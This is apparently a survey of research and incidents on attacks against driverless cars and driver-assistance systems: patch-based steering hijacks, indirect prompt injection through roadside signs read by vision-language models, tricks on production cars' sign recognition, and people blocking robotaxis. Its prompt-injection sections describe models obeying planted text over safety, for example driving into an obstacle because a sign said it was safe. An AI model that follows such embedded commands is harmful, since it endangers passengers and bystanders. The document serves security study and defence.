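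An attacker can also falsify a vehicle's estimated position without a laser. In *DisorientLiDAR*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) covered important roadside landmarks with a material that absorbs the LiDAR's infrared light. On the Autoware driving platform, hiding a few such landmarks made the estimated position drift noticeably. The attacker needs a copy of the victim's localisation model to know which landmarks matter, and has to cover them before the vehicle arrives.

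### Steering from the car in front

A camera-based attack can influence a vehicle's steering without changing its position estimate, but a fixed object works only while the car is passing it. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) put patches on a simulated highway billboard to make three vision-language driving models recommend a right turn, towards a concrete barrier. The models recommended the turn in 76% to 82% of frames, though this rate does not measure how often the car would complete it. In this scenario and a second one at a pedestrian crossing, the wrong recommendations typically lasted 6 to 8 consecutive frames, or three to four seconds at one frame every half-second.

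Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, moved the patch onto the back of another car. Their system, JackZebra, uses a lead vehicle with a rear display and a camera that watches the victim behind it. Before the drive, the attacker computes a small set of patches, each meant to make the victim's driving model steer by a certain amount. On the road, the system repeats the following steps:

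1. The rear camera measures the victim's distance and direction, and the lead car's satellite position shows where both cars are relative to the attacker's route.
2. The software calculates the steering correction that would bring the victim back to that route: correction = −(a × sideways offset + b × heading error), where a and b determine how strongly it reacts.
3. The display shows the patch whose expected effect is closest to that correction.
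4. The victim responds, and the camera measures again.

The minus sign means that when the victim car is too far to the left, the attack pushes it to the right. Lane-keeping systems work the same way, but here the correction reaches the car through its own camera. The feedback loop matters because changing the patch moved the victim's steering in the intended direction only about three-quarters of the time. With a fixed sequence of patches, those errors would add up.

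In one simulated run, the victim car was due to turn left at a junction, and the attacker wanted it to go straight. As the car began to drift left, the lead vehicle displayed a patch that pushed it right, then returned to a neutral patch once the car had crossed the junction. At red lights, the lead vehicle stopped and switched off its display so that the victim car would respond to the signal normally.

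The researchers took 13 ordinary routes and created three diversions from each, with one, two or three junctions. A hijack counted as successful if the victim vehicle came within about 6 metres of the attacker's destination before a time limit. They tested SimLingo, a vision-language driving model, and TCP, a smaller model that plans a path without language. JackZebra succeeded on 34 of the 39 diversions against each model.

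The attack succeeded less often on longer diversions: for the two models combined, it worked on 25 of 26 routes with one junction, 23 of 26 with two and 20 of 26 with three. If the three-junction result reflects an equal and independent risk of failure at each junction, the attack would succeed on about 42% of routes with ten. This extrapolation is rough because Sun and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to simulator crashes, the timing of traffic lights and narrow streets, of which only the last two might protect a real car.

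A passenger might not have noticed much, since the hijacked cars ran no red lights and, on average, braked hard less than half as often as unattacked cars on the same routes. At two of five stop signs, however, they did not make a required second stop after the lead car had moved off. Weather and light also affected the attack, which fell short in three of the 14 combinations tested on one route: two with heavy rain, and one in which low sunlight reflected off the lead car and changed the patch's apparent colours.

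For the main results, the attacker had the victim model's design and weights, or a close equivalent, but could not see its planned route or its outputs during the drive. To test the attack without that knowledge, the researchers computed patches on one version of TCP and used them against two others on four routes. One of these followed all four diversions to the end. The other, which had received further training, completed two and covered 89% and 79% of the remaining two. Because the models are closely related, the test resembles an attack on a car that has had a software update, and it is weak evidence that patches would transfer to a manufacturer's unknown system.

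The physical test was much more limited than the simulation. A toy-sized car drove indoors behind another that had a phone screen on its back, while a server ran TCP and sent the steering commands. The rear car was instructed to go straight. In one room, it steered an average of 20.5° left when the screen showed the "left" patch and 13.1° right when it showed the "right" patch. In the other room, it steered 10° right with the "right" patch. The screen showed the patches in a preset sequence, and there were no junctions and no destination. The test shows that a camera can pick up the patches from a real screen and that they change the steering, but not that the feedback loop can take a full-size car to a chosen place.

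Sun and colleagues tried one defence, a filter that smooths the parts of an image that have unusually sharp contrasts. It cut successful hijacks from 13 of 14 routes to 9. In four of the five failed hijacks, though, the vehicle still covered 98% to 99% of the diversion before drifting away near the end, so the filter would have done little to protect a passenger. The researchers hope for defences that compare the camera's data with maps, satellite positions and inertial sensors over a longer period, but did not test one. A simple alarm that sounds when the vehicle leaves its planned route might detect attacks that a check on single images misses.

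### Written commands

Vision-language models make a different attack possible because they can read text in a camera image and process it together with the operator's question or instruction. Words on a poster can therefore influence a decision as if they were part of the instruction. Computer scientists call this indirect prompt injection.

Plain signs often fail to change what a driving model does. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes some that left the model still stopping for pedestrians. A useful sign also has to work from viewpoints the attacker can't predict. The researchers therefore had one language model propose short commands, tested them on the target model and searched for the combination of words and colours that worked best across a set of images. The attacker didn't need the target model's weights, but had to be able to query it and know what questions the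 vehicle's software would send it.

The researchers tested OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5, both from 2024. Their headline success rates reach 81.8% for driving, 72.8% for drone landing and 95.5% for aerial tracking, though the highest tracking rate in their detailed results is 92.5%. The table gives success rates in percent, and those for the first three tasks come from images that were not used to design the signs.

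| Task | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, attack | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Aerial tracking | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Drone landing | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Small robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Small robotic vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

Without an attack, InternVL still gave the attacker's preferred answer in a third of the driving images, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer such errors without the sign but was far easier to direct. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to its better reading of text.

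In the driving task, the software gave the model six camera views of a street and a series of questions before the model chose an action. In one example, pedestrians were crossing and the correct action was to brake. With a sign in view, the model chose to turn left, and its output gave following the traffic signals as the reason. Signs in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders may not understand a command that the vehicle follows.

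The tracking task used CloudTrack, a drone system that looks for an object matching a written description. One program finds all the cars in view, and a vision-language model then checks each against the description. In the researchers' scenario, police send a drone to find a lost Santa Cruz Police Department patrol car. The scene contained an unmarked police car and a black civilian sports car. Without an attack, the model accepted neither as a Santa Cruz patrol car. After the researchers added the department's name to the image of the civilian car, the model accepted it, and its output gave the lettering as the reason. The attacker had to know roughly what description the police were using. The images came from a simulator, so the result shows how the model weighs lettering against a car's appearance, but not how well a real drone would read the lettering.

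The landing test was the only one in which a vehicle went to the wrong place. A simulated drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof until the researchers put a sign on the other, and then it flew to the one with debris in 92% of runs. This diversion took only one wrong decision, whereas diverting a car through several junctions would take a suitable sign at each.

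For the robotic vehicle, the researchers printed the signs and placed a second small robot in the way. GPT-4o recognised the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but still generated a command to proceed because the sign indicated that it was safe. The percentages are based on the commands the model gave for photographs from the robot's camera, not on collisions.

The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, well-chosen words in black and white worked 25.5% of the time, while poorly chosen words in optimised colours worked 6.3% of the time. Combining well-chosen words with optimised colours raised the rate to 72.8%. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80% for every model tested in physical trials, where the models chose between movements such as turning and stopping. The text had to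 be larger to work from further away, which limits how discreet a roadside command can be.

### Signs to obey and signs to ignore

One defence is to stop the model from acting on any text in the street, but the car would then also ignore signs such as "Road closed". Burbano and colleagues point out that accepting only authenticated signs has a similar drawback, because a road worker with a hand-held sign may be entitled to stop the car, and no car maker can register every such person in advance.

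Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call the problem "trust boundary confusion". An instruction to turn right may direct a car around a roadblock, be part of an advertisement or lead the car off a cliff. The words are the same in each case, and a camera image does not reliably show who wrote them or with what authority.

Their defence uses three separate calls to a vision-language model. The first only lists the text and symbols in the scene. The second compares them with the user's instruction and a set of safety rules, then classifies them as a legitimate constraint or an attempt to redirect the system. The third plans an action that follows either the sign or the user, depending on that classification. Separating the steps prevents the model from missing a sign or following it without checking whether it is legitimate.

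The researchers tested seven models on editing images and handling objects. With the defence, the models followed an average of about 2.5% of misleading signs and, in most cases, more than 95% of helpful ones. In one comparison, however, DeepSeek's model followed only 38% of helpful signs even with the full defence. A filter that removed every embedded instruction also stopped the system from following misleading signs, but it blocked all the helpful ones too.

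Without the defence, simple signs misled these models far less often than CHAI's signs. In the image-editing test, GPT-4o followed 8% of misleading instructions, and GPT-5, a newer model, followed none. The comparison isn't direct, because CHAI used optimised signs and asked the model an open question about what to do, while Chang and colleagues used plain text that competed with an explicit instruction from the user. A taxi with a destination is closer to the second case, so it may be harder to divert. But GPT-5 also followed only 3.7% of the helpful signs, so it resisted largely by ignoring signs altogether, which a car can't do safely.

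The evidence for driving consists of two edited street scenes. With the defence, the system ignored a billboard telling it to turn right and stopped for a "Road closed" sign. Without the defence, it got both wrong. Two examples are too few to establish an error rate for traffic. The defence also requires three model calls instead of one, and the researchers acknowledge that the delay may be a problem for a moving car. The defence is not suited to every attack. When an attacker with full knowledge of the model altered the pixels of the whole image, the system still followed 34% to 56% of misleading instructions.

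### How closely the test systems resemble robotaxis

None of these experiments used a commercial robotaxi. The position attacks come closest in the sensor they target, LiDAR, which is standard on many driverless vehicles. But the outdoor test assumed that the vehicle located itself by LiDAR alone, and it is unknown whether a Waymo taxi would detect a position error of several metres using its other sensors.

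JackZebra attacked research models that drove mainly by a single front camera. The closest commercial systems rely on cameras and learn steering directly from images, but an attacker would be unfamiliar with the manufacturer's model and safety checks. In CHAI's driving test, a general-purpose model chose the car's next action. If a taxi company used such a model only to interpret unusual scenes, and separate software checked for collisions, a sign would have much less influence on the car. Fernandez and colleagues chose their three models partly because the code was public and the models used no LiDAR. This makes the comparison between models fair, but it also makes the sample less representative of robotaxis.

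Alpamayo, a family of driving models from the chip maker NVIDIA, is closer to industrial practice. It produces a written explanation along with a planned path. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested it in simulation by corrupting the text of its instructions without changing their meaning, for instance by scrambling words or changing capital letters. In up to 72% of runs, the car strayed significantly further from the correct path than it did with clean text, and collisions increased. A simple text filter greatly reduced these effects. The attack requires access to the car's text input, which a person with a roadside sign doesn't have, and it makes the car deviate but doesn't control where it goes.

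The study also found that the explanation was a poor guide to the driving. Sometimes the path changed a lot while the explanation barely changed, and sometimes the reverse happened. An operator who monitored a taxi by reading its explanations could therefore miss a diversion, and would do better to check the car's location. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) examines whether an attacker could deliberately change the path a lot while barely changing the explanation, by altering all 16 camera frames that Alpamayo receives.

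## Tests on cars sold to the public

Researchers can't easily experiment on a company's driverless taxis, but they can buy, borrow or rent a car with driver assistance. They seldom know how its software works and often see only what appears on the dashboard, so most of these attacks are black-box. Most people who might attack a stranger's car would know just as little. Nearly all the tests concern traffic-sign recognition, in which a camera reads a sign and the car shows it to the driver or, in some models, uses it to set the cruise control.

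### Early tests on single models

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman International, which supplies electronics to car makers, reported what they believed was the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. On a test track in the Negev desert, they drove a car at 30 to 70 km/h past ordinary and altered speed-limit signs and read the system's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the altered signs worked, and those that worked on one lap worked on almost all the others. Some of these signs froze the recognition system for about a minute instead of producing a wrong speed limit, which the engineers also counted as a success.

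The 40% applies to a selected set of altered signs, not to any altered sign. The engineers started with about 1,500 designs, screened them against a second classifier in the laboratory and printed only a small selection of the best. But they counted it as a failure when the car did not react to an altered sign at all, which would be a success for an attacker who wants the car to miss a speed limit. Morgulis and colleagues named neither the car nor its software, and they reported no response from the manufacturer.

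*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes tests on a Tesla Model S with software version 2018.6.1. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* identifies the car as a Model S 75. Stickers on the road caused Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, to misjudge the lane and steer into the oncoming one. Morgulis and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated the false lane in real driving conditions, so the result is best treated as a controlled demonstration.

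In an abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, the team states that it had root access to the Autopilot computer, meaning full control of it, so this was not a black-box attack. The team used that access to study the lane recognition and, in a separate experiment, to steer the car with a wireless gamepad. The gamepad experiment was an ordinary intrusion, but the stickers needed no connection to the car once the researchers knew where to put them.

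Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability behind the gamepad experiment with updates in 2017 and 2018, but it announced no change to lane recognition. It called the sticker result "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot and should always be ready to do so. This reasoning holds only if the driver has enough time. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road made a car with automated lane centring leave its lane within a driver's reaction time.

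In the third early test, a simple alteration had the clearest effect on a car's speed. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports on a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X, both with a Mobileye camera system that used the EyeQ3 chip. The security company's researchers put computer-designed stickers on a 35 mph sign, and the camera read it as 85 mph. They then removed stickers one at a time to find when the attack would fail. It still worked with a single short strip of black tape on one digit.

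On a car with the right features, the cruise control then began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the testers braked well before it reached that speed. This happened only with the first version of the feature, and only if the driver switched on the cruise control in a particular way. Fortune (2020) quotes McAfee's Steve Povolny as calling it "quite improbable" that anyone would use the trick before cars became truly autonomous.

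Mobileye objected that a person could have misread the sign too, according to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*. The objection has some merit, since the test ended up using a crude change to a digit rather than a computed pattern. But a person who read the sign as 85 would probably notice that the limit made no sense on that road, whereas the car accelerated.

McAfee had told Tesla and Mobileye about the weakness in the autumn of 2019. Neither planned to fix the existing system, so older cars remained vulnerable. TechSpot reports that Tesla ruled out a fix for that generation of hardware. Mobileye told the researchers that its more recent cameras dealt with the problem. When McAfee tested a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera, the attack did not appear to work, though the testing was very limited. Tesla had by then stopped using Mobileye's cameras in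 new cars, and those cars did not seem to read speed-limit signs at all.

### Thirty attacks on four cars

Each of these teams reported an attack that worked on one manufacturer's cars, so their results could not show how often published attacks fail on cars in general. Ningfei Wang, Alfred Chen and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at a security conference in San Diego in early 2025. Their university, UC Irvine (2025), described the study as the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling consumer brands.

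The researchers tested three representative attack designs from earlier academic work on four car models, driven at 5 mph. The attacks were black-box and targeted stop signs and speed limit signs. Some were hiding attacks and others were appearing attacks.

Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, two worked, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6%. Both successes were against the stop-sign recognition of one car, on which the researchers tried six attack set-ups. Each successful set-up worked in all three of its runs.

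The 7% success rate is an average, and the actual chance depends on the attack and the car. An attacker who picked a published attack and a passing car at random would almost certainly fail, but someone who knew which attack worked on which model could expect it to work nearly every time, at least in similar conditions. A court might take that knowledge into account when judging recklessness.

The two percentages also measure different things. Laboratory studies of sign recognition typically count the video frames in which a model makes the mistake the attacker intended, as Ma and colleagues did in their tests on open models. Wang and colleagues checked whether the car's system showed the wrong result. A car could misread a sign in half of all frames and still show the driver the right one, or misread it in a few frames and show the wrong one throughout.

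### How memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues propose that much of the gap comes from a design they call spatial memorization. Once the software recognises a sign, it stores the sign and its position until the car passes that position, even if the camera loses sight of the sign. This is useful in ordinary traffic, where a lorry may block the view for a few seconds. Three of the four cars used this design.

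Memory has opposite effects on the two kinds of attack. If a single detection is enough for the car to store a sign, a hiding attack must succeed at every moment of the approach, because one correct reading defeats it. An appearing attack has to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues devised new measures of success to take account of this. In simplified form, if p is the chance that the attack works at any one moment and there are n independent moments, then

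success of a hiding attack = pⁿ

success of an appearing attack = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Over ten moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of working at all ten. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each has the same chance of failing at all ten, so it has about a 65% chance of working at least once. The appearing attack is therefore more likely to affect the car, even though it fools the model less often each time, and the difference grows with the number of moments.

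| Independent moments | Hiding attack, 90% at each | Appearing attack, 10% at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

The false stop sign made by Ma and colleagues worked in 47.8% of frames at night, but by the same arithmetic it would have a more than 99% chance of working at least once in ten frames. They also cite memory in arguing that the image could be fully effective at night against a whole recognition system. In UC Irvine's announcement, Wang gives the same reason for why faking a stop sign was "much easier than we expected".

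But successive frames show almost the same view, so real moments are not independent. Success also depends on distance. In one daytime test by Ma and colleagues, a detector recognised the false stop sign in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% of frames between 25 and 30 metres.

If the moments were so closely linked that the attack worked at all of them or at none, its overall chance of success would be the same as at a single moment, 90% for the hiding attack and 10% for the appearing attack. With weaker positive links, the chance over ten moments is between 35% and 90% for hiding and between 10% and 65% for appearing. Memory still helps the appearing attack and hinders the hiding attack, but by less than in the simple calculation.

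The rule for storing a sign matters at least as much. Suppose the software stores a sign only after three detections, and the ten moments are independent again. The hiding attack now has a 93% chance of success, because it fails only if the car detects the sign at least three times. The appearing attack's chance drops to 7%. Manufacturers could therefore protect a car against false signs by requiring more detections, but this would make real signs easier to hide. An outsider who doesn't know the rule can't predict from laboratory figures how a particular car will behave.

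The software can also detect a false sign too late for it to affect the car. In the simulated drives by Ma and colleagues, the older false signs failed to stop the car because the software recognised them only at short range. Memory can keep a false sign on the list until the car passes it, but it can't make the software detect the sign sooner.

### Other reasons for the failures

The results from the four cars don't fit neatly with memory for signs as the main explanation. The car that the attacks deceived has this memory, and they never deceived the one car without it. If memory were the chief obstacle to hiding attacks, the car without it should have been the easiest to deceive. Something else must have protected that car, though one car is too few to settle how much memory matters.

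Poor transfer from the researchers' models to the manufacturers' is a likely reason that attacks fail on production cars. Ma and colleagues report that, in simulated images, an older false stop sign worked 98.6% of the time on the model it was designed for, but between 0.5% and 20.4% of the time on seven others. An attack like that would probably fail on most production cars whether or not they had a memory.

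The low test speed may also have affected the results. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres to a sign, compared with just over 2 seconds at 30 mph, so the software had about six times as many chances to read each sign as it would in city traffic. If a car remembers signs it has detected, those extra chances make a real sign harder to hide and a false sign easier to plant. Hiding attacks might therefore do somewhat better at normal speeds than they did in this study.

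The study was limited to cars with driver assistance and did not test a driverless car, although UC Irvine's announcement refers to "self-driving vehicles" and mentions Waymo's taxi service. The paper lists five models, four of which were used in the main test, but does not identify which result belongs to which model. This protects owners but prevents others from checking a particular result or finding out whether the manufacturer has since changed the software.

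Wang and colleagues also used only existing attack designs, whose designers had not planned for a car that remembers signs. They did not test an adaptive attacker, who would study one model of car and adjust the attack to its responses. The 6.67% figure is a fair estimate of what someone could achieve with older published attacks on an unfamiliar car, but it would be a poor guide to what a patient attacker could do with access to the same model as the victim's.

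### Newer tests

In 2025, Ma and colleagues tested their newer images on cars from two leading brands, and the attack succeeded in 97% of runs. They drove each car past the image ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the image either straight ahead or to one side. A researcher in the back seat checked whether the false sign appeared on the dashboard or central screen. After each run, they moved the car away from the site so that any stored record of the sign would not affect the next run.

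The 6.67% and 97% figures come from different tests, so they do not show that production cars became less secure. Wang and colleagues averaged the results of older attacks of both kinds on four cars, while Ma and colleagues tested one new appearing attack, the kind that a car's memory makes easier. The images Ma and colleagues used had also transferred well between open models. However, they tested only two cars, which they did not name.

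The team also measured only what appeared on the screen. The false signs were a 5 km/h speed limit and, on one car, a warning of children crossing, and the team did not report that either car braked. The emergency stops in their study were simulated and used a false stop sign, a type of sign that one of the two cars could not recognise at all. The test is good evidence that a printed image can make a production car display a false sign, but whether the car would act on it depends on how the manufacturer uses the reading. The driver still chooses the speed if the car only displays the limit, but a car that sets its cruise control by the sign, like the Teslas in McAfee's test, may change speed by itself.

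This is also not an independent replication, because Wang and Chen co-wrote it. No other team seems to have repeated the 30-combination test. In their 2026 survey, Khan and colleagues conclude that there is still no comprehensive evaluation of perception attacks in changing real-world conditions for either single sensors or sensor fusion.

An attack that fools a model may not affect the whole vehicle, and this applies beyond road signs. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites a study in which attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on the vehicle once tracking, planning and control were included. Tests that use a real car's camera with different software therefore do not establish whether an attack would affect the car as sold.

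In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated whether flashing emergency lights might help explain 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They recorded a car with such lights using the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, the camera of a second, unnamed car and five cheaper add-on systems. They then ran the recordings through four publicly available object detectors.

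In the Tesla footage, the detectors' confidence scores for a car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and in three of the detectors they sometimes fell below 0.4. The effect was mainly a problem in the dark, and adding tracking software did not remove it. Someone could exploit it by setting off such lights near a chosen car, though the researchers did not stage an attack on a moving vehicle.

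Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detectors and warn that their findings may not explain the crashes. Investigators had already identified driver distraction as a primary cause. The US road-safety regulator told the researchers it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights. Tesla thanked them but said that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fell outside its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws.

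## Interference with driverless taxis in service

Driverless taxis have operated in San Francisco for several years, and there are simple ways to stop them that require no knowledge of the software. People have put traffic cones on the cars, stood in front of them and ordered dozens at once to the same street.

### Traffic cones on bonnets

In 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel began disabling robotaxis by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet. The group objected to San Francisco being used as a testing ground. Fortune (2023) reported that the group's "Week of Cone" came just before a 13 July hearing at which California's regulator was due to decide whether Waymo and its rival Cruise, a General Motors company, could operate around the clock. The regulator approved the expansion by three votes to one.

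KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes one of dozens of such incidents. Two masked people ran up to a car, put a traffic cone in place and made sure nobody was inside. The car's orange lights began to flash, and it did not move. A reporter for the news site Mission Local watched the group stop a Waymo and a Cruise in the middle of one street. In the activists' experience, company staff could arrive in as little as ten minutes. According to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, the cars were stuck until a technician reset them, so the companies apparently did not reset them remotely.

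Both companies defended their safety records, but neither answered questions about why a cone had this effect. The software may have mistaken the cone for one on the road ahead. That would be a perception error caused by an object someone chose, and so a very crude physical attack. Alternatively, the software may have correctly detected an object on the car, in which case it made no error.

### People in front of the car

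A person can stop a robotaxi by stepping in front of it. In a clip posted in September 2026, a man hides behind a pole and then jumps into the road in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Carscoops' *PSA* reports that the car stopped, and that the man appeared to make two similar attempts afterwards, though he stayed off the road in the last one. A Jeep stuck behind the taxi had to change lanes. Herger (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot*, places the scene in Austin and mentions a series of similar videos that Cruise's founder had shared earlier. The man's motive is unclear from the clip, and Carscoops includes no response from Tesla.

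The consequences are more serious when someone is in the car. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes an attack in San Francisco that January. A man shouted that he wanted to kill the three passengers of a Waymo for giving money to a robot. He punched the windows and tried to lift the car. The software doesn't let passengers take the wheel, and when they spoke to Waymo's support staff, the staff said they would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, and the car drove off once he had moved away. A police report supported this account. Waymo's spokesperson called the incident very unfortunate but a "rare occurrence", and said that support staff had stayed on the phone with the passengers.

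Attacks on occupied driverless taxis may well be rare. Waymo provided 15 million trips in 2025, and only a handful of such attacks have made the news. But press reports are not enough to calculate a rate, because passengers who got away unhurt may never have told a journalist.

A more violent attack followed on 9 May 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), two men stopped a Waymo at a San Francisco junction, and one of them grabbed the bumper. The car stayed still, and remote support declined to move it when the passenger, Sherman Watson, asked. The men smashed the windows and climbed on the car. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and said he had feared for his life. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) adds that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson could not sound the horn. Both accounts summarise the same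 San Francisco Chronicle article, so they count as one source, though the police recorded the incident.

Robbery is less well documented. A passenger in Los Angeles told the New York Times that five men on e-bikes had forced his Waymo to stop, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They gave up after about five minutes. *拦车抢劫还能这么干？* (2026), from the Chinese site 新浪汽车 (Sina Auto), describes a robbery in San Francisco in which the attackers broke two windows and punched the passenger three times. Waymo reportedly offered him five free rides. The story is based on one passenger's online post and may concern the May attack, so it doesn't establish that anyone has robbed a robotaxi passenger this way.

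Passengers disagreed about whether a human driver would have helped. One of the three caught in the January attack stopped using Waymo for a time and wanted the company to intervene when someone threatens its passengers. The man in Los Angeles felt safe in the car, with its cameras recording the gang, and thought a driver might have panicked and made things worse.

### Fifty orders to one street

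In July 2025, software engineer Riley Walz gathered 50 people on a long dead-end street in San Francisco, where they all ordered a Waymo at the same time and nobody took the ride. Waymo charged each of them a $5 no-show fee, about $250 in total, according to SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead-End SF Street In Prankster’s DDOS Attack* (2025).

Bedigan (2025) reports in The Independent that Waymo's service shut down in the immediate area. Hong (2026) adds in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* that the company disabled rides until the next morning. Waymo did not respond to Hong's request for comment, and many of the details come from Walz's posts.

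Walz called the prank a "DDOS", or distributed denial of service, an attack in which many computers send a server so many requests that it can't serve its ordinary users. Here the requests were valid orders from real customers. The prank didn't depend on making the cars misread anything or misjudge their own positions.

The prank also brought 50 cars to a place Walz chose, whereas JackZebra, which steers a car by showing patches on a lead vehicle, works on one car at a time. But Walz's cars arrived empty. To abduct a passenger, an attacker would need to divert a taxi that is already carrying one, and ordering a taxi does not do that.

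### How caution becomes a weakness

A robotaxi stops for people because hitting someone is so much worse than stopping for no reason. Let p be the probability that a person is in the car's path, H the cost of hitting them and S the cost of an unnecessary stop. On average, stopping is the better choice if

p × H > (1 − p) × S.

If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever it estimates that the probability of a collision is above about 0.01%. Real driving software is more complicated, and this isn't any company's rule, but any plausible weighting of the two outcomes gives a low threshold. Someone can therefore hold the car in place by keeping its estimate above that threshold.

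Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, described the same problem to NPR in a report carried by KQED. Wan said developers make the software as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be very serious, but the car may then fail to drive normally even when that is safe. Wan found that ordinary objects on the road could cause dangerous driving behaviour. That research used open-source data, so it doesn't show how Waymo's or Cruise's software worked.

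An adversarial patch usually has to fool a model the attacker has never seen, and older published designs mostly failed on production cars. Someone who blocks a driverless taxi by standing in the road doesn't need to fool the model, because the car is right to detect them. Better perception would make this interference more reliable, and a second type of sensor would only confirm that someone was there.

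Someone who blocks a car usually has to stay beside it, in view of its cameras, and can do little more than keep it where it is. A hiding attack, by contrast, could in principle make a car drive into something, and the attacker could set it up and leave. The street incidents are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous a successful hiding attack would be.

Operators could relax the rule and let a car, or a remote employee, push past someone who is threatening the passengers, as a human taxi driver might. But the decision would depend on camera images, and the person at the bumper could be drunk, confused or trying to help. If the software made the decision, anyone who could trick it into detecting a threat might get the car to drive at a bystander. Waymo's refusal to move a car with someone close to it avoids that danger but leaves passengers exposed to the person threatening them. A smaller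 change, such as letting passengers sound the horn or contacting the police faster, would carry much less risk.

### Charges and lawsuits

In the cases that reached prosecutors, people were charged with damaging the cars, not with stopping or deceiving them. The San Francisco District Attorney (2024) charged one person with 17 counts of vandalism, each alleging more than $400 in damage, for allegedly attacking Waymos on 17 occasions between 24 and 26 June 2024. The defendant pleaded not guilty. The cars' cameras had captured every incident. KQED's *Man Charged in 17 Waymo Tire Slashings Was Caught by Robotaxis’ Cameras* reports that a judge ordered the defendant held in custody because of a potential risk to public safety.

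Waymo also sued the same person, seeking around $22,000 in compensation for 19 cars and $66,000 in punitive damages, Dodds reports in The Independent. In a second suit, for roughly $183,000, Waymo accused a Tesla owner of deliberately ramming one of its cars and threatening the representative who came to the scene.

One prosecution did involve a cone. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) announced four vandalism counts against a man over four incidents in July and August 2025. In the first, he allegedly dived onto a Waymo's bonnet and put a cone on its sensors. In the last, he allegedly stamped on an occupied car's windscreen until the glass caved in. Three counts were for damage above $400, and the fourth was for lesser damage by someone with earlier vandalism convictions. The announcement does not match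 the counts to the incidents, so it is unclear how prosecutors treated the cone.

Placing a cone on a car does not fit a vandalism charge well if the cone leaves no mark. Safe Street Rebel's members asked NPR for anonymity because it was unclear whether their protest was legal. Neither NPR's report on the cones nor Hong's report on the mass hailing mentions any charges.

Prosecutors also filed charges against a 14-year-old over a Waymo that burned in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024, according to KTVU's *Waymo vandalism in San Francisco Chinatown pinned on teen, charges forthcoming*. In July 2026, Los Angeles police arrested a man accused of attacking a Waymo in East Hollywood, and *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that he faced possible vandalism charges. All these reports date from early in the cases, so they record the accusations without showing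 how the cases ended.

The police classified the attack on Watson's taxi only as "malicious mischief", although he had been trapped inside and feared for his life. Barmann reports that the police couldn't seek a warrant for the taxi's footage unless Waymo, which owned the damaged car, wanted to press charges. Waymo refused to give Watson the footage.

### Computed attacks outside research

No account of these incidents suggests that anyone used a computed pattern. Even if the public record showed no such case elsewhere, that would be weak evidence that none had occurred, because an attacker can take down a sign or switch off a display within minutes, and the company holds any recordings from the car's cameras. Even the victim of an attack may not get to see them.

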